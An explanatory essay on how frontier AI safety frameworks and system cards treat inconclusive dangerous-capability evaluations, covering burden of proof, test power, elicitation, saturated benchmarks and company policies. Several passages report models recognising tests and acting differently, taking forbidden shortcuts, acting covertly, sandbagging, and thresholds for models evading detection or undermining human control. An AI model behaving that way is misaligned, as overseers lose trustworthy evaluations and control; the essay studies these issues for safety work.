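# How self-assessment frameworks for frontier AI treat answers of "we don't know"

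## What can "we don't know" mean in a company's assessment of its own AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that develop these models also assess their dangers, mostly under rules they wrote themselves. They test whether a model could take over the work of AI researchers, help someone break into computer networks, or help a person with little training make a biological weapon. Often nobody knows the answer. The company then has to decide whether to add safeguards as if the danger were real, release the model as if it were not, or carry on as before.

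In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from September 2026, Anthropic asks whether the model could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Its answer begins, "It is difficult to say with full confidence". The company therefore treats the model as though it had the ability, and adds protections such as software that screens conversations for weapons work.

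Written tests were more useful when models scored worse than biologists on them, because a company could then argue that its models would be little use to a would-be weapon maker. That argument was failing by early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to the AI evaluation group METR (2026). Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test where experts averaged 0.22. But a high score does not show that a beginner can keep cells alive in a dish with the model's help.

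Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt a set of tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them had the internet, and about half also had the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to pick. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

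Nine successes are too few to estimate the effect precisely. The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues also pooled the evidence from all five tasks, an analysis they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helped at all.

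The effect looks much bigger on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions from about 5% to over 17%. Both findings can be right, since answering a question about a procedure and carrying it out are different skills, but they don't give a company a single number to act on.

The other problem is that these trials take a long time. Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running, and a team of four had spent more than a year on the project, according to a METR post by someone who helped run the trial. The post also suggests that such trials may underestimate what a determined person could do. For example, about 40% of participants never uploaded an image to the AI, though images may help explain why an experiment failed.

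### The documents and the tests behind them

A company's answer, or its lack of one, can turn up in several kinds of document.

| Document | What it is | Who writes it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | A developer's public rules for assessing severe risks from its models and acting on the results | The developer | Its own staff, who have to apply it; regulators; the public |
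| System card | An account of a new model's tests and safeguards, which comes out with the model | The developer | Customers, researchers, journalists |
| Risk report | A periodic judgement of the overall risk from the developer's models after safeguards | The developer | Outside reviewers; the public, sometimes with passages removed |
| Questionnaire | A fixed list of questions about a developer's models or practices | A regulator, customer or watchdog asks; the developer answers | Whoever sent it, and sometimes the public |
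| Audit | A check of the developer's claims or conduct against evidence | An independent reviewer | The developer, and whoever else has a right to the findings |

Most frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards once the developer judges that a model has reached them. Ability is easier to measure than risk, though a limit on the risk itself would be more natural. Aviation regulators set such a limit when they fix an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an association of AI developers, explains that most AI frameworks do not set one, because frontier AI lacks aviation's long record of failures to calculate from.

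Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold is still not easy, because many thresholds are defined by phrases such as "significantly help", with no number attached. Anthropic has a higher threshold for models that could stand in for the rare experts a team would need to develop a new kind of weapon. In June 2026 it decided that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of this threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It reached the same verdict on its November model. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November verdict, but asked in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) what kind of higher score would have triggered the threshold.

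Developers run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do. Company staff run most of them, sometimes with outside testers, and the people who decide on a release read the results first. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three common approaches. A developer can compare the new model with an older one that it considers safe enough. It can test for a particular skill that experts think would remove a key obstacle to an attack, such as guiding a beginner through laboratory work. Or it can simulate a large part of an attack from end to end and measure how much the model helps, roughly as Hong and colleagues did.

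All of these tests use stand-ins, because nobody asks volunteers to make a real weapon. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls them proxy tasks. Developers also cannot test continuously, and the same paper describes the usual remedy, a safety buffer, in which the developer sets the pass mark so that a model that passes is still some distance from the threshold. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, says evaluations should measure the risk a model adds beyond the tools a person already has, which is why the laboratory trial included a group with only internet access.

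### Where the frameworks came from

METR proposed the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. Between the two, ahead of an international summit on AI safety, the UK government published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), a menu of practices for companies to consider. These included setting thresholds in advance, committing to safeguards at each one, preparing to pause if the safeguards were not ready, and bringing in independent auditors. *Emerging Processes* already expressed doubt that any set of tests could detect every identified risk reliably enough, and suggested also looking at wider evidence and setting some thresholds deliberately low.

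Sixteen companies then agreed on a common text at a summit in Seoul, which the UK government published on 21 May 2024 as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a framework and say which severe risks it would consider intolerable. The UK government announced that, in the most extreme circumstances, companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below their thresholds. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025 twelve had published frameworks, and METR found capability thresholds in nine of them. The Seoul pledge depends on whether a risk stays below the threshold, but it leaves each framework to settle what to do when a company cannot tell.

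### Four kinds of unknown

In the simplest case, "we don't know" means that nobody ran the test. Anthropic sometimes omits trials with human participants for models that do not push the frontier, because it thinks the results are unlikely to change its assessment. That may well be a sensible use of effort, but it means the company's view of those models rests on inference from other evidence.

Sometimes a developer does run a test and the result is inconclusive. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could plan and run online influence campaigns, and the model scored within the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the test appeared saturated, meaning that models now score too high for it to distinguish between them. Both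 objections are fair, but the score was worrying, whereas the main result of the laboratory trial was mildly reassuring. "Inconclusive" can therefore cover evidence that leans either way.

A question is unmeasurable when no adequate test for it exists. One of Anthropic's evaluations asks a model to design DNA fragments that would get past the screening at gene-synthesis companies and then assemble into a dangerous virus. The computer that grades the designs may pass some that would never yield a working virus and fail others that are valid. Anthropic doubts that the scores are good evidence of whether the designs would work, and it intends to drop the test. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one virus out of ten, well below the level at which Anthropic would register even low concern, but given the test's flaws, that result offers little reassurance.

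Finally, the developer may know the answer but withhold it from the reader. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's August 2026 assessment of its models, is redacted. Outsiders cannot tell whether a missing passage contained a reassuring number, an alarming one or an admission that the company did not know.

These meanings should be kept apart because they call for different responses. More testing helps when a question is untested or the results are inconclusive, though inconclusive results may call for a trial with many more participants, not just a rerun. An unmeasurable question needs new science, which no developer can promise by a release date. A withheld answer requires only permission to publish it or access for a trusted reader. The same question can change status from one model to the next. For example, the evidence on whether AI helps novices in the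 laboratory is inconclusive for the models of mid-2025, and the question is untested for each later model until somebody repeats the trial.

### Three ways to treat a missing answer

An unknown counts as risk if a missing answer has the same consequences as a finding of danger, and as clear if it has the same consequences as a finding of no danger. Sometimes an unknown changes nothing, either because the assessment does not ask the question or because no answer, including "we don't know", would have any consequence.

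A few words in the framework often determine which of these applies. Under a rule-in trigger, a developer must add safeguards only once evidence shows that a model has reached the threshold, so it need not add any if the answer is missing. Amazon's framework has a rule-in trigger, since its safeguards apply "when evaluations demonstrate" that a model has crossed the threshold. A rule-out trigger requires safeguards unless evidence shows that the model has not reached the threshold, so a missing answer counts as risk. OpenAI reasoned this way when it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework.

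*Model evals for dangerous capabilities* suggests that a developer that cannot turn a threshold into a test score could instead set two scores, a low one that prompts a fresh look at the risks and a high one that serves as a conservative commitment. This helps, but a model can still score between the two, and the developer needs a rule for that case.

"Counts as clear" and "changes nothing" are easy to confuse because both can end with a release and no new safeguards. The difference is that proof of danger obliges the developer to act under a rule-in trigger, but has no set consequence where the unknown changes nothing. That obligation also affects whether the developer has any reason to look for proof. An earlier Anthropic policy, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, listed abilities that might pose serious risks but for which the company had not yet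 set a threshold or safeguards. Anthropic promised to keep assessing them, but until it set a threshold, no finding about them would automatically have required a particular safeguard.

Not knowing is less worrying when the necessary safeguards are already in place. Anthropic notes that in such cases it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold. The answer would not change the safeguards, because the company has already acted as if the model had crossed it.

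### The same trial under each treatment

Suppose that three developers each have the laboratory result from Hong and colleagues for a model of their own, and that two of them have a threshold at which a model at least doubles a novice's chance of completing the core sequence. (The doubling is invented for this example.)

One of these two developers has a rule-out trigger. The confidence interval reaches 2.62, so the trial has not excluded a doubling, and the developer must filter biology conversations, limit who can use the unfiltered model, and tighten security against theft. The filters also block some legitimate scientific questions. The other developer has a rule-in trigger. The ratio is 0.79 in the main result and 1.42 in the pooled analysis, and neither demonstrates a doubling, so this developer releases the model with no new safeguards and without breaking its own rules. The third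 developer's framework doesn't cover novices in laboratories at all, so the study has no effect on its release.

If the threshold had been a tripling, the whole interval would lie below it, and both developers with a threshold could record a "no" at the usual 95% confidence level, at least for these tasks and these models. If the threshold had been any help at all, the probability that the model had crossed it would be 85.5% in the pooled analysis. A developer willing to act on what is likely would call that a yes, while one that insists on 95% would still say that it doesn't know. When the threshold is only "significantly help", the developer can choose among these readings after seeing the data.

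## When is a clean test result evidence of safety?

Developers often argue that a model is safe because it did badly at dangerous tasks. They can set this out in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), safety cases often assume that a model probably can't cause harm with an ability it didn't show in testing. How reliable this assumption is depends on how likely the test was to reveal the ability if the model had it.

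### What a clean result is worth

A result is clean if the model shows no sign of the dangerous ability. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the model is dangerous all the same:

P(dangerous, given clean) = P(clean, given dangerous) × P(dangerous) ÷ P(clean)

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is dangerous. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous. A test that detects 60% of dangerous models would miss 80 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 800 harmless models, the other 760 get clean results. Of the 840 clean results, 80 come from dangerous models, so a clean result lowers the chance of danger from 20% to about 9.5%. With the same false alarm rate, a test that detects 95% of dangerous models would miss only 10, and a clean result would lower the chance to about 1.3% (10 out of 770). Without a test, the chance stays at 20%.

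A clean test result is evidence of safety if the test flags a larger share of dangerous models than of harmless ones. The first share is the test's power, and the second is its false-alarm rate. When the power is higher, a harmless model is more likely than a dangerous one to get a clean result. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous and both rates are 5%. Then 950 models get clean results, and 190 of those are dangerous. That is still 20%, so a developer learns nothing from a clean result about whether its model is dangerous.

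The laboratory trial of novices shows how low statistical power can be in practice. Hong and colleagues planned for 18.8% of people to succeed with the internet alone and 40.4% with AI, which would have given the trial 90% power with about 75 people per group. The tasks turned out to be much harder than they had assumed. Using the success rate they saw in the internet group, they calculated that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, and 73% to detect a tripling.

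| Test | Power | Chance of danger after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 20% |
| Laboratory trial, if "dangerous" means doubling a novice's odds | 36% | 14% |
| Weaker test in the example | 60% | 9.5% |
| Laboratory trial, if "dangerous" means tripling a novice's odds | 73% | 6.6% |
| Stronger test in the example | 95% | 1.3% |

All the rows start from 20%, and the tests have a 5% false-alarm rate. The two rows for the trial use only its finding of no significant effect. The AI group did slightly worse than the other group, which is a bit more reassuring than the lack of a significant effect alone.

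The starting figure matters too. Someone who began at 50% would still be at about 30% after a clean result from the weaker test, so two careful people can read the same system card and disagree about the release. A test's power is also hard to measure directly, because the developer would need a set of models it already knew to be dangerous. Without one, it has to judge the power from how it ran the test.

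### Sixty failures in a row

Many tests consist of repeated attempts at a task. If a model succeeds with probability p each time, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the success rate. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Sixty clean trials therefore give an upper bound of about 5%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300.

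Whether a 5% success rate is low enough depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. At that rate, an attacker who makes 14 attempts has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. This often fails in AI testing, because the same model makes every attempt and tends to make the same mistakes. Experts and generalists who tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic reported that it kept converging on the same design, however they prompted it. Sixty attempts at one bad design are not much more informative than a single attempt. Or suppose that the sixty trials were six tasks with ten runs each, and that all ten runs of a task always came out the same way. Then there are only six independent results, and the upper bound is 39%. (The shortcut would give 50%, but it is too rough for so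 few trials.)

A fault in the set-up can do the same thing. When outside evaluators tested Claude Fable 5, the safeguards flagged some of their prompts. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that those prompts never reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model answered instead, and evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had written each answer. Evaluators who connected their own software to the model got a refusal, which they could score as a failure. A long run of failures might then be due to one filter and be weak evidence of the model's abilities.

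### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out the most a model can do. If they try less hard than a determined user would, they can miss an ability that the user will find.

In October 2024, after reviewing its first year under its framework, Anthropic admitted that some evaluations had lacked "basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N or chain-of-thought prompting", according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Best-of-N means letting a model answer several times and keeping the best answer, and chain-of-thought prompting means asking it to reason step by step. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models, and said it was now tracking such gaps.

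The same review found that Anthropic had not explicitly designed the tests in one domain to establish the safety buffer it had promised in the framework, a margin large enough to cover a sixfold scale-up in training. Anthropic could not predict the margin with confidence using its techniques, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. It judged the risk minimal and changed the policy to acknowledge the difficulty. Even if those tests were good evidence about the model tested, they were much weaker evidence about a model six times the scale.

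More recent measurements suggest that small choices still matter. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell whether a conversation comes from a test or from real use. An earlier benchmark had asked every model the same five questions, chosen for their performance on GPT-4.1. Li's team started from a pool of 20 questions, tried every combination of up to five on a sample of the conversations, and kept the best combination for each model. The fixed questions understated the ability by up to 0.08 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, though for GPT-5.4 they did about as well as the tailored ones. Li's team notes that nobody could have known in advance which models the fixed set would suit.

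Safeguards can also hide a model's abilities. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that the more restricted version scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The blog post attributes the loss to cybersecurity filters that were triggered by unrelated tasks. Anthropic avoids much of this problem in its biology tests by using a version of the model trained without safeguards, although even that version occasionally refused or underperformed.

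A determined attacker might train a model for one dangerous task. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* argues that developers underestimate risk by not testing versions trained this way. It found that only OpenAI had committed to such testing, and it found limited evidence that the company had followed through.

It is unclear whether weak elicitation also explains the disappointing laboratory result. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and their use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). But those who used it more, or uploaded more images, did not do significantly better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues think that using AI well may take skills that few of the participants had. That would fit this pattern, but the pattern would also fit if the models were not much help.

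### Saturated benchmarks

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 widely used text benchmarks to see how many could still separate the best models. For each one they calculated a saturation index, exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7, which corresponds to a gap of no more than about 0.6 standard errors.

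The exact count depends on a debatable choice about how to weight test size. The researchers used the square root of the number of questions to stop the largest benchmarks from dominating, so a test with 10,000 questions counts as if it had 100. This makes the noise look larger. When they used the full number, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five, though the ranking barely changed. Older benchmarks also seemed more saturated (54.5% of those over five years old, against 42.9% of those under two), but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, notes that this trend was not statistically significant.

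Most of these are general benchmarks, but tests for dangerous abilities have the same problem. Anthropic recently updated the software for its virology test. Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Opus 5 scored 0.55 on the new version, while on the old one Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. Anthropic reasonably doesn't consider these differences meaningful, so the test can no longer show whether one of these models is more dangerous than the other.

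If harmless and dangerous models get the same scores, moving the pass mark doesn't help. A low mark flags every model, and a mark above all the scores flags none. Either way, the test is as likely to flag a harmless model as a dangerous one, so the result leaves the developer's 20% estimate unchanged. The estimate also stays at 20% if the developer dismisses every alarming score because the test is saturated, even if the test really is saturated.

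### Models that recognise a test

A test can also lose power because the model realises it is being tested. Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. The models' AUROC scores, which give the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, the newest in each family did best.

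The researchers treat these scores as an upper bound on what models would notice unprompted. This assumes that the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked, and a model that was hiding its other abilities could hide this one too.

Recognising a test affects the result only if the model then behaves differently. There is some direct evidence that models do. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert behaviour, and introducing reasoning about being tested reduced it.

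*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment from November 2026 that suggests how large the effect can be. The experiment gave models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and tried only the wording that seemed most informative because the runs are expensive.

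Still, a drop of that size would badly weaken a test. Suppose an evaluator runs the task ten times and raises an alarm at the first shortcut. If the runs are independent, the evaluator would catch the behaviour 98% of the time at a rate of 34%, but only 52% of the time at 7%, even though the model would behave no better outside the test.

Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during its automated behaviour tests and found signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the system card offers little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers know that the power of the tests is in doubt but can't tell how much to discount it.

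All of this evidence is about conduct, such as cheating or acting covertly. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the drop from 34% to 7% to a virology score, which measures ability. The concern in a test of ability is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it could. Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1.

### Results that arrive after a stronger model

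Hong and colleagues ran their trial from 26 June to 22 August 2025. GPT-5 became available to participants on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, so most of the work relied on older models. The paper came out in February 2026. By November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) was reporting that its new model had put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a computer-checkable form in 30 hours. This suggests how far models had advanced since the trial, although it doesn't measure skill in a biology laboratory.

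A clean test result goes out of date as soon as a new model arrives that might do what the tested one could not. The age of the test matters much less when the result shows danger. If the AI of mid-2025 had tripled novices' success rate, there would be little reason to expect later models with the same safeguards to help less.

### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

Luca Righetti, later a senior author of the laboratory trial, described another asymmetry in a 2024 essay, *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*. A model that fails an easy test is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Written virology tests are easy compared with guiding a beginner through laboratory work.

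As a hypothetical example, an easy test might raise an alarm on 99% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones. If the chance of danger was 20% before the test, a clean result lowers it to 0.6%, which is lower than the strongest test in the table gets it. An alarm raises it only to 29%, so the test can rule out danger but can't confirm it.

Righetti proposed a "gold standard" trial for showing that AI could help non-experts make a dangerous virus. Non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with AI mentors and half with only the internet. Each would get $50,000 and something like a garage laboratory, and would have to find the method, buy the equipment and get past suppliers' checks themselves. The trial by Hong and colleagues is a step towards this, but it supplied the laboratory and materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified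 some of them. A sceptic could therefore have questioned even a strongly positive result. Righetti also expected people to disagree about whether a 5% success rate would be enough to justify drastic action, or whether it would take 50%.

A model can easily score too high on a test for the result to rule out danger, even when the test is too easy for a high score to show that the model is dangerous. For example, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks where Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable.

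Tests with human participants leave the same gap. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI averaged 0.277 on a virology test, against 0.051 for those without it. The advantage disappeared on a long virology task for which everyone received the key scientific paper. This result suggests that AI mostly helped by saving people a search, but it comes from only one task. In the laboratory, AI made no clear difference to whether participants completed the core sequence.

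The invented example shows how little such a combination can settle. After the easy test raises an alarm, the chance of danger is 29%. If a laboratory trial with 36% power and a 5% false-alarm rate then comes out clean, the chance falls to about 22%, close to the developer's starting estimate. If the trial had found an effect, the chance would have risen to 75%.

Running the cheaper tests first is still sensible. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), an external study for the European Commission, recommends saving the most costly evaluations for models that pass a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk uses. This works well while most models fail the cheaper tests. In early 2025 the researcher Buck Shlegeris predicted, in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, that "inability arguments will fail over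 the next year". His prediction was about right for biology. Anthropic calls the resulting uncertainty a "zone of ambiguity", according to AI News' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*.

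## What do company frameworks say must happen when evidence is inconclusive?

In May 2025, Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 2.2), required the company to show that a new model was far enough below each capability threshold. If it could not, it had to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Anthropic dropped that rule when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Google, Meta and OpenAI have similar rules for particular dangers, but their frameworks also allow an inconclusive answer to have no effect.

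### Where the developer has to show safety

Version 2.2 set four conditions. Anthropic had to identify the most likely and most serious ways to misuse the model, and run tests that gave "strong evidence that the model does not have the requisite skills". It had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get useful results, even from a version without safety training. It also had to forecast how far the scores might rise before the next round of tests. If it could not meet these conditions, it had to add its next level of safeguards, ASL-3, and check that the model did not need the level above. If it could not then show that the ASL-3 safeguards were good enough, it had to restrict the model's release and the training of more capable ones.

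Anthropic expected to need this rule. In a footnote, it predicted a "substantial period" in which models would not be demonstrably close to a threshold but the company would still be unable to rule out the risk. A developer whose only evidence was the laboratory trial of novices would probably have been in that position, since the trial could not exclude a large effect.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, has a similar rule for hacking. Meta starts with simple challenges, such as breaking into a single vulnerable machine. If the model solves at least 75% of the challenges in any category, with ten attempts at each, Meta must test it on realistic ones, such as breaking into a defended network of several machines. Until those tests are complete, Meta provisionally rates the model "high" risk and does not deploy it.

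The first threshold is easy to reach. If all the challenges were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that succeeded on only 13% of attempts would solve about 75% of the challenges within ten attempts, because 1 − 0.87^10 is about 0.75. A low threshold makes sense here, since Meta wants these tests to "validate the absence of risk". After the harder tests, however, the evidence must show that the risk is present. The model keeps its "high" rating only if it shows "reliable and consistent success", for example by taking over a corporate network without setting off any alerts. Meta therefore treats a model as dangerous while the harder tests are pending, but could then treat it as safe if the results are inconsistent.

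For loss of control, where people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system, Meta keeps the burden of proof on itself for longer. One of its advanced tests checks whether a model can recognise that it is being tested, adapt its behaviour and avoid detection. The model counts as having this ability if Meta "cannot rule out" its presence "with reasonable confidence". This rule applies only to models that have already passed a simpler checkpoint, such as reliably completing software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more.

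Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches one threshold when it is stealthy and aware enough of its situation that Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. Google first carries out periodic risk assessments, then adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning if it finds the risk unacceptable. It can also accept the risk if it judges the model "very unlikely" to have the tendencies needed to undermine control. An earlier version gave no explicit criteria for accepting the risk at its misalignment thresholds, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

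If a model may be sandbagging (underperforming on purpose), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) suggests either finding a way to test it that overcomes this or using "a conservative upper bound" on what the model would have scored had it tried. If that score could be anywhere from 50% to 70%, for instance, OpenAI would use a figure near 70%.

### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) recommends that any frontier developer whose models reach certain thresholds "make a strong argument" for safety. For known types of chemical and biological weapons, the argument should show that neither using nor stealing the model will make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This puts the burden of proof on the developer. But Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations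 unilaterally, because it fears that pausing alone would let less careful companies set the pace.

Some of its promises do not depend on that standard. Anthropic will keep or improve its ASL-3 protections against known types of chemical and biological weapons, so those protections no longer depend on answering the question about novices. For other dangers, it promises specific security and monitoring projects and regular risk reports. The reports must discuss whether Anthropic believes it has crossed each threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the recommended standard.

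If Anthropic cannot make the strong argument, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide what to do. Under version 2.2, the same two people decided whether the evidence was good enough, but the policy specified what had to happen if it was not. The new version sets one very low threshold, for AI systems that are widely relied on and could "plausibly" carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The recommendation applies once a system reaches that threshold, but there is no automatic halt.

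Anthropic does commit to delaying development in two situations, both involving models that have crossed its threshold for automating AI research:

- If it has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is about to develop one, it will require a strong argument for safety before proceeding.
- If it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument, it will wait until its own safety measures match theirs.

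Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies, and says it will then use its best judgement. It would also "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but uncertainty about competitors does not in itself oblige it to wait. These triggers for caution require positive evidence about other companies, which may be harder to get than evidence about the model.

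### Where the developer can wait for evidence

Amazon's rule requires safeguards once evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. It is the clearest example of a rule that treats an inconclusive result as if the model had not crossed the threshold. Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research often work the same way.

Anthropic will consider its threshold met "if we determine" that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress has accelerated dramatically. The second condition requires that the rate of progress has either doubled or is expected by Anthropic to double, and that there is a plausible case that automation is largely responsible. If models normally improved in a year as much as they would from a ninefold increase in scale, doubling that rate would mean a year's improvement matched that from roughly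 an 81-fold increase.

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been but the overall rate stayed constant or slowed. It reasoned that the existing trend might then continue. This is defensible if the danger is runaway acceleration, but it also means that AI could be doing much of the work without crossing the threshold, as long as something else was slowing progress.

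Google's first threshold of this kind depends even more on hindsight. A model reaches it once it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has sped up substantially as a result. OpenAI has two alternative signs for its highest self-improvement threshold. One is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, which could give some warning. The other is a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace lasting for several months, so a developer relying on this sign would have to wait months to say that the threshold had been crossed.

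Google's general rule is harder to classify. Google deems the risk acceptable if an assessment "indicates" that a model has reached none of its thresholds. If the assessment indicates that the model has reached one, Google has to judge whether its safeguards have reduced the risk enough. Neither clause clearly fits an inconclusive assessment. A reader could take the first clause to require positive evidence of safety, or to cover any test that fails to find danger. Google adds that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

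OpenAI's general rule is similarly ambiguous. OpenAI promises not to release models that "reach" its High threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risk, which seems to require evidence that a model has actually reached the threshold. But it wants its evaluations to indicate when a model "may have" reached a threshold, which is a much lower bar. At the Critical level, the framework calls for halting further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

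The April 2025 framework was still in use in September 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) called it "the foundation" of its approach in a separate document on how its practices fit Californian and European rules. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported "preliminary evidence" that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the threshold and linked to the April 2025 announcement of the framework.

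In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was already working on replacement rules. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify this requirement. Such a rule would move the burden of proof to an earlier stage, although OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

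OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, organises protections by stage. They include sandboxes (isolated computing environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and defences against misuse and misalignment after release. A company that applies such protections to every model at a given stage doesn't need a clear test result before using them.

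The remaining two companies, xAI and Microsoft, are difficult to place. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, but its final version of August 2025 did not. Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. The final framework says xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", which leaves xAI to decide how much evidence it needs and whether to act on it. Microsoft ties specific security measures to capability levels, so the consequence of a high rating is clearer, but this does not by itself settle which rating an inconclusive test should produce.

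### Early warnings and the final say

A safety buffer can make inconclusive results less of a problem. Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical ones, to catch models that might cross a critical threshold before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google examines how close it is to the critical one and draws up a response plan, which usually includes safeguards. But if Google judges that the model is still far from the critical threshold and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. That could be the right response to a saturated test, but it also means that Google must investigate when a model reaches an alert threshold, and doesn't necessarily have to add safeguards.

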